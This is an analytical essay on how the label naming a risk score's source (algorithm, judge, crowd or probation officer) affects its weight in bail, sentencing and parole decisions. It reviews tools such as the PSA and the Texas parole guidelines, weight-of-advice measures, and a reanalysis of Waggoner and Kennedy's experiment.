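# How the Named Source of a Risk Score Affects Its Use in Sentencing and Parole

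## Risk scores in sentencing and parole, and who is named as their source

In criminal justice, a risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or break the conditions of release. Judges see these scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial and when they pass sentence. Parole boards see them when they consider releasing a prisoner early. In each setting, the judge or board reads the score along with other material about the defendant or prisoner, and then decides.

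People who read a risk score usually also learn something about its source. The page may carry the name of a statistical tool, a probation officer's signature or a parole board's letterhead, and more than one of these can accurately describe where the same score came from. If a report puts a man's chance of reoffending at 60 percent, a judge might rely on that figure more or less depending on whether it came from an algorithm, another judge, a panel or the officer who interviewed him. Few studies test this directly, and most of those are survey experiments rather than observations of real courts.

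### What goes into a score and what comes out

Experts estimate risk in three ways, as Slobogin explains in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026). In a clinical evaluation, the evaluator considers whatever seems relevant and combines it however they see fit. Structured professional judgment limits the evaluator to a fixed list of factors but lets them decide what overall risk those factors indicate. Actuarial assessment fixes both the list and the weights, so the result is a calculation. Most of the scores that courts and parole boards see are actuarial.

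The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US tool for decisions about release before trial, is simple enough to score by hand using the full points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). It uses nine factors, all matters of record, to predict separately whether a person will fail to appear in court, be arrested for a new crime, or be arrested for a new violent crime.

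In an invented case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never served a sentence. His points are as follows, with a dash where a factor does not count toward a prediction.

| Factor | His answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
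|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current offense violent, and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
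| Missed court, past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court, longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last row comes from a second set of tables, which convert raw points into a score from 1 to 6 for the first two predictions and a yes-or-no "violence flag" for the third. The flag starts at four points, so he is well short of it. If he were 23, he would lose the two points for age and his new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 4. His failure-to-appear score would not change, because age is not a factor in it.

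The points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, the PSA's developers seem to have rounded those estimates to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The review also finds that most tools in use around the world rest on older statistics of this sort. Machine learning is rare, and the only deployed example Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify is in Pennsylvania's parole system. This matters when interpreting experiments on source labels, because a participant who sees the word "algorithm" may picture something much more elaborate than a table with eleven rows.

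A score of 5 means that people with similar records, as a group, got into trouble again at a particular rate, which can be lower than the word "high" suggests. Slobogin cites one actuarial instrument whose six groups had reoffending rates from about 5 percent to about 30 percent. The tools also sort people imperfectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to fail had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

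### Pretrial release, sentencing and parole

Pretrial risk assessments predict a narrow set of outcomes over a short period. NLADA's *Risk and Needs Assessments*, a guide for public defenders, describes the pretrial question as whether the person will miss court or commit an offense while released. A single judge or other judicial officer decides, and the real choice is often which conditions to set on release.

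At sentencing, judges consider the risk of reoffending over a longer period, but they also weigh retribution and deterrence, so a judge can believe a risk score completely and still pass a sentence that seems to ignore it. Some jurisdictions restrict how judges may use the score. Under the California Rules of Court's *Standard 4.35. Court use of risk/needs assessments at sentencing* (2025), a judge may consider the results when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and on what terms, but should not use them to decide whether to lock the person up or for how long. The standard cites the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* to support this limit. Virginia, by contrast, uses a tool that recommends some people for diversion from prison.

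A group usually decides parole, after the person has served part of the sentence. According to the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Voting Options Brochure*, a Texas parole panel has three members, typically one board member and two parole commissioners. The first member reviews the case and votes, then the second does the same. If they agree, the decision is final and the third does not vote, so a panel decision can come from two people reading the same file in turn rather than from a group deliberating together. For certain serious offenses, two-thirds of the full Board must agree.

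The Texas score also differs from the PSA's in kind, because it combines a prisoner's estimated risk with the severity of the offense. According to the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines Annual Report FY 2025* (2026), a prisoner gets up to 10 points for fixed facts such as age at first commitment and prior incarcerations, and up to 9 for things that can change, such as prison discipline and completed training. The total gives a risk level, which a matrix combines with offense severity to produce a Parole Guidelines Score from 1 to 7. A 7 marks the best prospects, whereas high numbers on the PSA are bad. A man with 5 points is a moderate risk. His Guidelines Score is 6 if his offense is in the lowest severity class and 2 if it is in the highest, although his estimated risk is the same. A woman with 5 points counts as low risk because the Board uses a separate scale for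 women.

The Guidelines Score combines a prediction of risk with a judgment about how serious the crime was. A panel member who gives the score little weight might doubt the prediction or disagree with the judgment.

### From the tool to the decision-maker

An assessor looks up the shoplifting suspect's record and enters the nine answers. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids assessors to add up the points by hand, so software does the arithmetic. The *PSA Scoring App*, one such program, also matches the scores to release conditions and prepares the report for court. The report, which the judge reads before deciding, must show the suspect's result on each factor and keep the three scores separate.

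A report could truthfully attribute the "5 out of 6" to the software that calculated it, the officer who supplied the answers, the researchers who estimated the weights, or the outside organization that publishes the rules for the calculation.

At sentencing, the score often appears in a presentence report that carries a probation officer's name. The officer investigates the defendant and writes the report for the judge. In California, the Judicial Council of California's *Amendments to the California Rules of Court* (2015) required the report to include any available, reliable risk assessment information. For the federal courts, the U.S. Courts' *PSI report* guidance makes the officer responsible for every section and describes the officer as the court's "independent investigator". A judge who trusts the officer may also trust a score the officer only copied into the report. The officer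 may also have changed the score, in which case it comes from both the tool and the officer. Slobogin notes that evaluators sometimes adjust an actuarial result in light of other facts, and that research has found such adjustments often make it less accurate.

Parole boards go further and put their own name on the result. In Texas, a consulting firm designed the guidelines, an outside researcher later re-validated them, and institutional parole officers calculate each prisoner's score. These officers also interview the prisoners and write the case summaries, according to the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Review Process*. The panel nonetheless receives the result as a score under the Board's own guidelines. The form in the West Virginia Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024) names the LS/CMI, a widely used commercial risk tool, but converts the prisoner's total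 into the Board's own points. A total of 24 falls in the "high" band and becomes a 3.

### Source, recommendation and decider labels

A source label identifies who or what produced a score or recommendation, as in "Public Safety Assessment: 5 out of 6" or "the probation officer rates him 5 out of 6."

A recommendation label is official text that turns a score into advised action, such as "release recommended". For the PSA, this text comes from local policy. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each jurisdiction must write a Release Conditions Matrix that matches scores to conditions before it starts using the tool. The recommendation therefore includes a policy choice that is not part of the score, and two counties could respond differently to the same scores of 4 and 5, one advising regular check-ins and the other no conditions.

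A decider label states who makes the final decision, as distinct from who produced the score. The Arnold Foundation's explanatory leaflet, *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, assures readers that a judge will always make the final decision. The Texas rules contain a similar statement about the Board and its voting panels. Such wording could plausibly change how people feel about a score, for instance by making an algorithm seem less threatening, even though the score's source stays the same.

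A single court report can carry all three labels. Most experiments vary only the source label and either hold the other two constant or leave them out. Even if participants in such a study discount a forecast because it came from an algorithm, a judge may not discount "release recommended" on an official form, where county policy also backs the advice.

The wording of a risk score can mislead, whoever is named as its source. California's drafters warn that a report that merely calls a defendant "high risk" may wrongly imply that he is a great danger to the public, when the tool may have predicted only further drug use.

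### The label effect and the presence effect

Most research on risk scores in court compares decisions made with a score to decisions made without one. The difference is the presence effect, the change in a person's judgment when they see a score. The label effect is the change in judgment when only the label differs and the number and the case stay the same.

In a hypothetical case, a judge who sees no score puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 40 percent. An estimate of 60 percent would move her to 46 percent if it were attributed to an algorithm, and to 52 percent if it were attributed to a probation officer. The presence effect is 6 points under the first label and 12 under the second, and the label effect is the 6-point difference between them. Researchers therefore always measure a presence effect under some label, even if they don't think of it as one. A presence effect near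 zero for one source does not rule out a label effect, since the same estimate might have moved the judge if it had been attributed to another source.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) tests the presence effect with a field experiment in which judges received the PSA in some cases and not in others. The preliminary data showed little overall effect on their decisions, with some signs of more leniency toward women and more strictness toward men whom the tool rated as risky. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, summarizing later analyses of the first randomized field trial of such a tool (1,891 cases), report that judges who had the PSA followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, but that their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. The 70 percent does not measure the PSA's influence, because judges would have made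 many of the same decisions anyway. And since judges received the tool's name, scores and recommendations together, the trial cannot separate their response to the scores from their response to the name.

Parole statistics are even harder to interpret. In fiscal year 2025, Texas panels approved about 8 percent of prisoners with a Guidelines Score of 1 and about 78 percent of those with a 7. The gap may reflect deference to the score, or panel members might have voted much the same way without it, because they also read about the offense and the criminal history. The figures therefore don't establish a presence effect or a label effect.

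A similar problem affects a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, which looks more like evidence about names. In that study, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The prosecutor's office may have carried special authority, or prosecutors may have recommended what the judges would have chosen anyway. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to give judges the same recommendation under a different name.

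Testing the label effect requires comparing decisions about the same case with the same score, changing only the score's named source. This is hard to do in a working court. Researchers can withhold a score from a random half of cases without deceiving anyone, but they can hardly tell a judge in a live case that a colleague produced a score that came from software. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from vignette experiments, in which participants judge written cases whose details the researchers vary at random, and their decisions don't affect anyone's liberty.

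## How to measure the weight given to a labelled score

In most experiments on advice, a participant reads a case and gives a first estimate, sees an estimate from another source, then gives a final estimate. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* credits it to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The "judge" is the person who receives the advice, often an online volunteer who has never worked in a court.

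To test the effect of a label, researchers ask each participant to estimate the risk, show them a score with a randomly assigned label, and then ask for a final estimate. One participant reads that an algorithm puts the risk at 70 percent, and another reads that an experienced judge does. Without the first estimate, researchers could still compare the two groups' final estimates, but they would not know how much each participant's estimate had changed.

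The usual measure of movement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final − first| / |advice − first|

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. A second measure, distance to advice, is the gap that remains at the end:

distance to advice = |advice − final|

Suppose a participant first estimates a defendant's risk at 40 percent and then sees a score of 70 percent. Under one label she raises her estimate to 58 percent, which is 18 of the 30 points toward the score, so the weight is 0.6. Under another label she would have raised it only to 49 percent, for a weight of 0.3. If she releases anyone below 50 percent, she would detain this defendant under the first label and release him under the second. With a cutoff of 45 or 60 percent, her decision would be the same under both labels. An experiment can therefore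 find a clear label effect on weight but none on decisions if the cutoff fell between the two final estimates in few of its cases.

Distance to advice, the gap between a person's final estimate and the score, is easier to compute but is a weaker measure of how much the person used the score. If the score is 70 percent, someone who starts at 68 percent and ignores it ends up 2 points away, while someone who starts at 10 percent and moves halfway ends up 30 points away. Randomly assigning the labels helps because starting estimates should then be similar on average under every label.

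### Where the ratio fails

The weight of advice works well as a measure when the advice is some way from the participant's first estimate and the participant moves part of the way toward it. Otherwise, it can be misleading. The table also includes a signed version, which drops the absolute-value bars. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) uses the signed version, while *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation* (Waggoner and Kennedy, 2022) uses absolute values for forecasts of reoffending.

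| First | Advice | Final | Weight, absolute | Weight, signed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 58 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 40 | 70 | 49 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 21 |
| 40 | 70 | 25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 45 |
| 40 | 42 | 46 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | undefined | undefined | 0 |

The third row is the most worrying for research on labels. A participant who distrusts the source and moves from 40 to 25 percent gets the same absolute weight as one who moves halfway toward the score. If a label led many people to move away from the score, the absolute formula would make the label look persuasive. The signed formula avoids this, but researchers often then set negative values to zero, which makes participants who moved away from the score indistinguishable from those who ignored it.

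In the last row, the advice matches the first estimate, so the formula divides by zero. Researchers have to drop such cases, even though the advice may have made the participant more certain. Near-matches are almost as bad because a small change in the estimate produces a very large weight, as the fourth row shows.

The method of averaging can also change which source ranks highest. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. They received advice labelled as coming from a municipal AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When Liu and Sinchaisri fitted one weight per source to all the data, the municipal system ranked highest at 0.65 and the other two tied at 0.55. When they calculated a weight for each forecast and averaged those,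 the human expert ranked highest at 0.44, with the personal assistant at 0.41 and the municipal system at 0.38.

The two methods disagree because the pooled fit gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first estimate. If someone moves 8 points toward advice that was 10 points away in one case and 40 points away in another, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The pooled figure is about 0.24, because a gap four times as large counts sixteen times as much. Neither ranking in the city-manager data is evidence of a label effect, because participants encountered the sources on different tasks in a fixed order, and the differences between the averaged weights were small enough to be chance.

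Yaniv, in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, also found that people gave advice less weight the further it lay from their initial opinion. If an experiment put the algorithm label on scores close to people's first guesses and the judge label on scores far from them, the algorithm would appear more persuasive for reasons unrelated to its label. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose replacing the ratios with weights estimated by regression. This avoids dividing by zero, but researchers still need comparable cases under each label.

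Different behaviour can produce the same average weight, even when the average is computed well. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30 percent of the way towards the score, or from 30 percent of people adopting it and the rest ignoring it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analyzed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people declined more often than they compromised, and full adoption was fairly rare. A label could raise the mean by leading more people to consider the score at all, or by leading those who compromise to move further. The mean doesn't distinguish these effects, which would have different consequences in a courtroom.

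### How much weight a source deserves

A weight of 0.3 is too low or too high only by comparison with what the source deserves. There is a standard benchmark for this. Suppose the participant's own estimate and the source's estimate are both unbiased, meaning that neither runs systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent. If she gives the source a weight *w*, the variance of her final error is

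(1 − *w*)² × own error variance + *w*² × source error variance

and the value of *w* that makes this as small as possible is

*w* = own error variance / (own error variance + source error variance)

Suppose her own estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 20 points, a variance of 400. A source she believes is equally accurate should get a weight of 400 / (400 + 400), or 0.5. A source she believes has a standard deviation of 10 points should get a weight of 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. If she starts at 40 percent and sees a score of 70, as in the earlier example, she should end at 55 percent with the first source and 64 percent with the second.

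So a label can change the weight for good reasons, by changing what people believe about accuracy. The benchmark can also be used in reverse, to work out what accuracy a given weight implies. The weights of 0.6 and 0.3 from the earlier example would be right for someone who thought the first source had a standard deviation of about 16 points and the second about 31. A label effect alone is therefore not evidence of prejudice for or against algorithms. To show prejudice, an experiment would at least have to give the same accuracy figure under both labels, and participants would have to believe it.

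Yaniv's other findings partly match the benchmark. More knowledgeable people discounted advice more, which is correct under the benchmark if their own errors are small. But people also tended to weight their own opinion above the advisor's, which is harder to justify when they have no reason to think they are better forecasters.

The independence assumption is doubtful in sentencing, where the judge and the probation officer have often read the same file and may make the same mistakes. Shared errors push the ideal weight further from 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a source with a standard deviation of 10 points should get a weight of 1 instead of 0.8, and a source with a standard deviation of 30 points should get about 0.14 instead of 0.31. A more basic difficulty is that nobody observes a defendant's true risk, only whether he reoffends, so researchers can check a source's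 estimates only across many people. In practice the benchmark is most useful for working out what a participant would have to believe for her behavior to make sense.

### How little people moved in an early experiment

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) applied the three steps to yes-or-no predictions of reoffending. They recruited 103 people in the United States, most of whom had served on a jury, and asked each of them about 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants read a short description of the defendant's charge and criminal record, predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and rated their confidence. They then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was right for 68 percent of defendants, and answered again.

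Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent. Of these changes, 340 were toward the program's prediction and 50 were away from it. Participants' accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, although the program's accuracy was 68 percent.

The 7.6 percent figure understates the program's influence, because participants already agreed with the program in 3,692 cases and had nothing to change. They disagreed in 1,458 cases and switched to its answer in 340 of those, or 23 percent. Yes-or-no answers also hide smaller changes. Someone whose private estimate rises from 40 to 49 percent still answers "no", and the study did find that people grew more confident when the program agreed with them.

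The choice of denominator also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that participants followed the program more readily when it predicted no new crime. But participants had started out more pessimistic than the program, so they had many more disagreements of that kind to resolve. As a share of initial disagreements, the net reduction was larger when the program predicted a new crime (26 percent, from 309 to 229) than when it predicted no new crime (18 percent, from 1,149 to 939).

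All of this concerns the presence effect. Every participant saw the same source label, "a computer program similar to the one used by judges in Broward County", so the study could not compare responses to the same prediction attributed to a person. The label may also have made the program seem more authoritative by associating it with judges. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the 340 changes may have been second thoughts rather than responses to the prediction.

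Follow-up experiments tested ways to increase the program's influence. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended made no detectable difference, and neither did paying them for correct answers. Paying them to agree with the program raised the share of changed predictions by 6 to 8 percentage points. Each of these conditions had only 20 participants, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect of feedback.

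### What low use implies for the label effect

If people barely use a score, an unattractive label can't reduce its influence by much. If a different name had made the Broward County participants ignore the program completely, the 340 changes toward its prediction would have disappeared, which is under 7 percent of all predictions. A label that halved the program's influence would have altered about 3 percent. An attractive label could have a larger effect, because participants kept their own prediction in 1,118 of the cases where they initially disagreed with the program. A source they found very convincing could in principle have changed those as well, which is another 22 percent of predictions.

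For numerical estimates, too, the label's effect in percentage points is the difference in weight multiplied by the gap between the score and the first estimate. Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual average weight at 0.2 to 0.3, though Liu and Sinchaisri's averages were nearer 0.4. At a weight of 0.25, a score 30 points above the first estimate raises the final estimate by 7.5 points, and a label that halves the weight reduces that shift by 3.75 points. That would change the decision only for defendants whose estimated risk was already close to the cutoff. An effect this small could still matter across thousands of cases, but an experiment needs many participants to detect it, so a null result from a small experiment is only weak evidence that the label has no effect.

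### Stated trust and measured use

People's answers about whether they trust algorithms seem to be a poor guide to what they do with a score, though they would be much easier to collect. Waggoner and Kennedy measured both. Their trust scale had eight items, with statements such as "Using algorithms improves the output quality for organizations", and they calculated the weight of advice separately, using participants' forecasts. Agreeable people, meaning those who are warm and cooperative, reported slightly more trust in algorithms, but they did not give an algorithm's forecast detectably more weight, relative to a crowd's, than less agreeable people did.

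Himmelstein and Budescu state a similar conclusion in the title of a 2023 article cited in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, that people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict whether or how they use it.

One reason for the mismatch is that a trust scale measures attitudes toward algorithms in general, while a participant judging a case has to choose between a particular score and her own guess. She may think well of algorithms but feel sure about this defendant, or dislike them but move toward the score because she has no idea what the answer is. Participants also lose nothing by saying they distrust software, but their predictions become less accurate when they ignore a good forecast.

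Labels can change how people rate advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), readers gave AI-written advice with a non-AI label higher marks for overall quality than the same kind of advice with no label. Whether the label would also have changed where they put their money is a separate question. For a risk score, measuring the label's effect on decisions requires a first estimate, made before the person sees the score, and a final one made after.

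## Lay people's forecasts when the source is a judge, a crowd or an algorithm

Lay people who forecast reoffending seem to give the same number the most weight when told it came from an algorithm, less when told it came from a judge, and the least when told it came from a crowd (the average of many people's separate estimates). The effect is modest, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from one group of political scientists.

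*Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) reports a series of experiments on forecasts of political events and of reoffending. People were quite trusting of algorithms relative to other sources of advice, even when they knew very little about the algorithm or when the researchers told them that humans are just as good at the task. The *Journal of Politics* published the work in 2022. That year Waggoner and Kennedy also published a study of personality and trust, which includes the exact wording of the labels and the full regression results for one experiment on reoffending, so readers can work out the size of the effect.

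### Eight defendants and three labels

The participants were 395 US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each received $2 and judged eight real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The researchers chose only defendants who had scored between 2 and 8 out of 10 on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. This excluded the most clear-cut cases.

The profiles were short. One described a 22-year-old man charged with possessing cocaine, with no earlier convictions and no juvenile charges. Another described a 27-year-old man charged with possessing methamphetamine, with five earlier convictions. Participants typed the probability that the defendant would commit another crime within two years and then saw advice such as "80%" under one of three labels:

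- "A judge with more than 10 years of experience."
- "A group of 200 people recruited from Mechanical Turk," whose ratings the researchers had supposedly averaged. (The main text of the article puts the group at 300.)
- "An algorithm developed by computer scientists and criminal justice researchers," which had supposedly drawn on the records of thousands of earlier defendants.

The screen then repeated the participant's first forecast and invited them to change it or retype the same number.

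All three sources gave the same advice, so no source had the advantage of scores closer to people's first guesses. The researchers found no difference in results between advice centered on the defendant's COMPAS score and advice picked at random. Participants apparently gave an arbitrary number about as much weight as a real estimate. They had only a few lines about each defendant, which gave them little chance of telling a good forecast from a bad one, and a judge who sees only a final score may not do much better.

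For half the participants, the source could change from one defendant to the next, while the other half saw one source throughout. Whether the source could change made no detectable difference either, which suggests that people don't need to see more than one source to treat them differently. But everyone had read at the start that the advice came from online workers, a judge and an algorithm, so even people who saw only one label knew what the others were.

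### How far each label moved people

Waggoner and Kennedy's appendix compares average responses to the three labels, with the crowd as the baseline. Adding the judge and algorithm coefficients to that baseline gives the following averages.

| Label | Weight of advice | Final distance from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.156 | 27.4 points |
| Judge | 0.229 | 23.5 points |
| Algorithm | 0.290 | 20.8 points |

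At these weights, someone who started at 50 percent and saw a score of 80 would finish at about 55 percent if the score was labeled as a crowd's, 57 if it was labeled as a judge's and 59 if it was labeled as an algorithm's. The labels account for only about 3 percent of the variation in weight. The rest comes from differences between participants, between defendants and between one answer and the next.

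The distance column shows that distance from the score fell, so on average the algorithm label must have brought people closer to the score. The label's apparent persuasiveness therefore can't be due only to moves away from the score, which the absolute weight of advice also counts but which would have increased the distance.

The differences are less certain than the standard errors in the appendix imply, because the regression treats all 3,274 forecasts as independent. Each participant made about eight of them, and someone who ignores advice about one defendant will probably ignore it about the next. In the worst case, where every participant saw a single source and reacted identically to all eight defendants, the true standard errors would be about 2.8 times as large (the square root of 8). The algorithm's lead over the crowd would still be about 3.6 standard errors and the judge's lead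 over the crowd about 2, but the algorithm's lead over the judge would be only about 1.6, which could easily be chance. The true errors are probably much smaller than in this worst case, because many participants saw a mixture of sources and few people are that consistent. Even so, the evidence that people prefer the algorithm to the crowd is much stronger than the evidence that they prefer it to the judge.

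The counts are also slightly inconsistent. If 395 people each judge eight defendants, they make 3,160 forecasts, so the appendix must include at least 114 forecasts from people outside the stated sample.

### Reading the main regression table

The main table in Waggoner and Kennedy's article appears to contradict these averages. The coefficients are −0.072 for the algorithm label and 0.006 for the judge label, and neither differs detectably from zero. On its own, the table would suggest that the labels made no difference.

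These coefficients mean something else, because the model also lets the effect of each label depend on two personality traits. "Need for cognition" is the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, and "need to evaluate" is the tendency to form opinions about everything. The estimated effects on weight, relative to the crowd label, are

algorithm effect = −0.072 + 0.093 × need for cognition − 0.035 × need to evaluate

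judge effect = 0.006 + 0.054 × need for cognition − 0.033 × need to evaluate

The main coefficient is the effect for someone who scores zero on both traits. Both scales run from 1 to 5, so no one can score zero. To get a meaningful number, one has to calculate the effect at scores people can have.

| Need for cognition | Need to evaluate | Algorithm effect | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (impossible) | 0 (impossible) | −0.072 | 0.006 |
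| 1 | 3 | −0.084 | −0.039 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.102 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.288 | 0.177 |

For someone in the middle of both scales, the algorithm label adds about 0.10 to the weight and the judge label about 0.07. The average effects from the appendix are somewhat higher for the algorithm (0.134) and almost the same for the judge (0.073). If participants scored a little above the midpoint on need for cognition, that would explain much of the difference between the two algorithm figures. The two regressions also use slightly different sets of forecasts. The rows for scores of 1 and 5 are less reliable because they depend on the effect changing linearly all the way to the ends of the scale.

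A second model in the same table replaces these traits with agreeableness and openness to experience, which participants rated from 1 to 7. Its main coefficients are 0.120 for the algorithm and −0.030 for the judge. At the midpoint of 4 on both traits, the effects are 0.136 for the algorithm and 0.074 for the judge, close to those in the appendix. The judge label's main coefficient is therefore 0.006 in one model and −0.030 in the other, but in both models the label leads a typical participant to give the advice more weight than the crowd label does.

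### Does personality change the label effect?

Waggoner and Kennedy's most prominent finding is that people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, give more weight to an algorithm relative to humans. This is partly because they gave less weight to the crowd. Each extra point on the need-for-cognition scale lowered the weight given to advice labelled as a crowd's by 0.047 and raised the weight given to advice labelled as an algorithm's by 0.046. It barely changed the weight given to advice labelled as a judge's (a rise of 0.007), so the judge's weight rose relative to the crowd's mainly because these participants discounted the crowd more.

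The table has 16 interactions, one for each combination of four traits, two labels and two outcomes. Each estimates how much a trait changes the effect of a label. Four pass the usual 5 percent threshold, when chance alone would produce about one. The two outcomes, weight and distance, come from the same answers, so a fluke in one could easily show up in the other. After a standard correction that divides the threshold by 16, only the link between need for cognition and the algorithm label's effect on weight remains significant. The finding that agreeable people finished closer to a judge's advice than to a crowd's, which the abstract also mentions, no longer passes the threshold.

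Even the surviving result depends on a weak measure. Waggoner and Kennedy describe need for cognition as a two-question scale, but only one of the four personality statements in their appendix is clearly about enjoying thinking. The other three are about holding opinions or staying neutral. I therefore trust the average label effects much more than any account of how people with different personalities respond to the labels.

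### What else the labels told participants

The three labels differ in more than the source they name. The judge label describes one person with an official position and ten years of experience. The crowd label describes 200 people with no claimed expertise. The algorithm label names two kinds of expert who built the tool, describes its method and mentions thousands of past cases. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a participant who prefers the algorithm's advice does so because software produced it, because experts designed it, or because thousands of records sound like a better basis for a forecast than one career.

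The mention of thousands of records may matter a good deal. Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, asked 661 online workers what they wanted from an algorithm that helps judges pass sentence. One part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of designs whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The six features were:

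- the role of humans
- where the data came from
- how many facts about the defendant the algorithm used
- how many past cases it had learned from
- who designed it
- whether its code was public

Participants consistently preferred algorithms with more data behind them, although the descriptions included nothing about accuracy. When they ranked the features directly, over 200 of the 661 participants put the number of past cases first, more than chose any other feature. The number of facts about the defendant came second. More data does not always mean better forecasts. Waggoner and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which an algorithm with two inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which had 137.

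If people respond this way to a label as well as to a product description, then mentioning "thousands of past defendant records" would lead them to give the advice more weight whether or not the word "algorithm" appeared. This is an inference, because the conjoint experiment measured which designs people preferred, not how far they moved toward a score. Researchers could test it by varying the named source and the mention of past records independently, for example by telling some participants that the judge had studied thousands of past cases and others only that "an algorithm" had produced the number.

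Kennedy and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment and concluded that the public cared little about several features that commonly worry scholars. This can't be true of every such feature, or at least not in every sample, because Waggoner and colleagues' participants strongly favored public code and a human role at the point of decision. The preference for a human role concerns who is labeled the decider. People may find an algorithm more acceptable when a human has the final say, even if this does not change how much weight they give its score.

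The group's experiments also covered hybrid advice, from an expert and a computer together, which people trusted more than advice from either alone. This could be sensible. If a participant, an expert and an algorithm all have errors of the same size, and the errors are independent, the standard benchmark is for the participant to give either source alone a weight of 0.5 but the average of the two a weight of 0.67. Hybrid advice is also closer to a presentence report, where a probation officer's judgment often accompanies a tool's score. But the officer and the tool usually draw on the same criminal record, so the second source deserves less extra weight than in this example.

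### Telling people that humans forecast just as well

Before the task, Waggoner and Kennedy told every participant that "even untrained individuals can do very well" at predicting reoffending, sometimes better than trained people or computer algorithms. This should have encouraged people to keep their own estimates, and perhaps to think better of the crowd, but the algorithm label still ranked first. Because everyone read the same introduction, the study can't show whether the statement reduced the algorithm's lead, or by how much.

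The statement in the introduction was roughly fair for this task. Dressel and Farid, whose profile format Waggoner and Kennedy copied, had found that laypeople predicted reoffending about as accurately as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated that experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but the algorithms did better in three other datasets. A participant who applied the statement to risk scores in general would therefore have overestimated human forecasters.

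By the standard benchmark, participants who thought the algorithm exactly as accurate as themselves should have given its advice a weight of 0.5, but they gave it 0.29. Taken at face value, that weight would be right for someone who thought the algorithm's typical error was about 1.6 times their own. The corresponding figure is 1.8 for the judge and 2.3 for the crowd. The crowd's figure is the hardest to defend, because the average forecast of 200 similar people will usually be more accurate than one person's.

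Participants may have underused all three sources, and the crowd most, so the algorithm's lead does not show that they relied on it too much. A presence-effect study by Green and Chen also suggests underuse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its participants predicted more accurately with an algorithm's recommendations than a control group did without them, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm itself. On average, they would have been more accurate had they followed the advice more closely. The advice also reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect among high-risk defendants was racially unequal.

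### Lay forecasters and real decisions

Waggoner and Kennedy present their experiment as a study of sentencing, but participants forecast reoffending rather than choosing sentences, and no defendant's liberty depended on their answers. Waggoner and Kennedy also note that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be more educated and more liberal than the public, and so may be more willing to trust automation.

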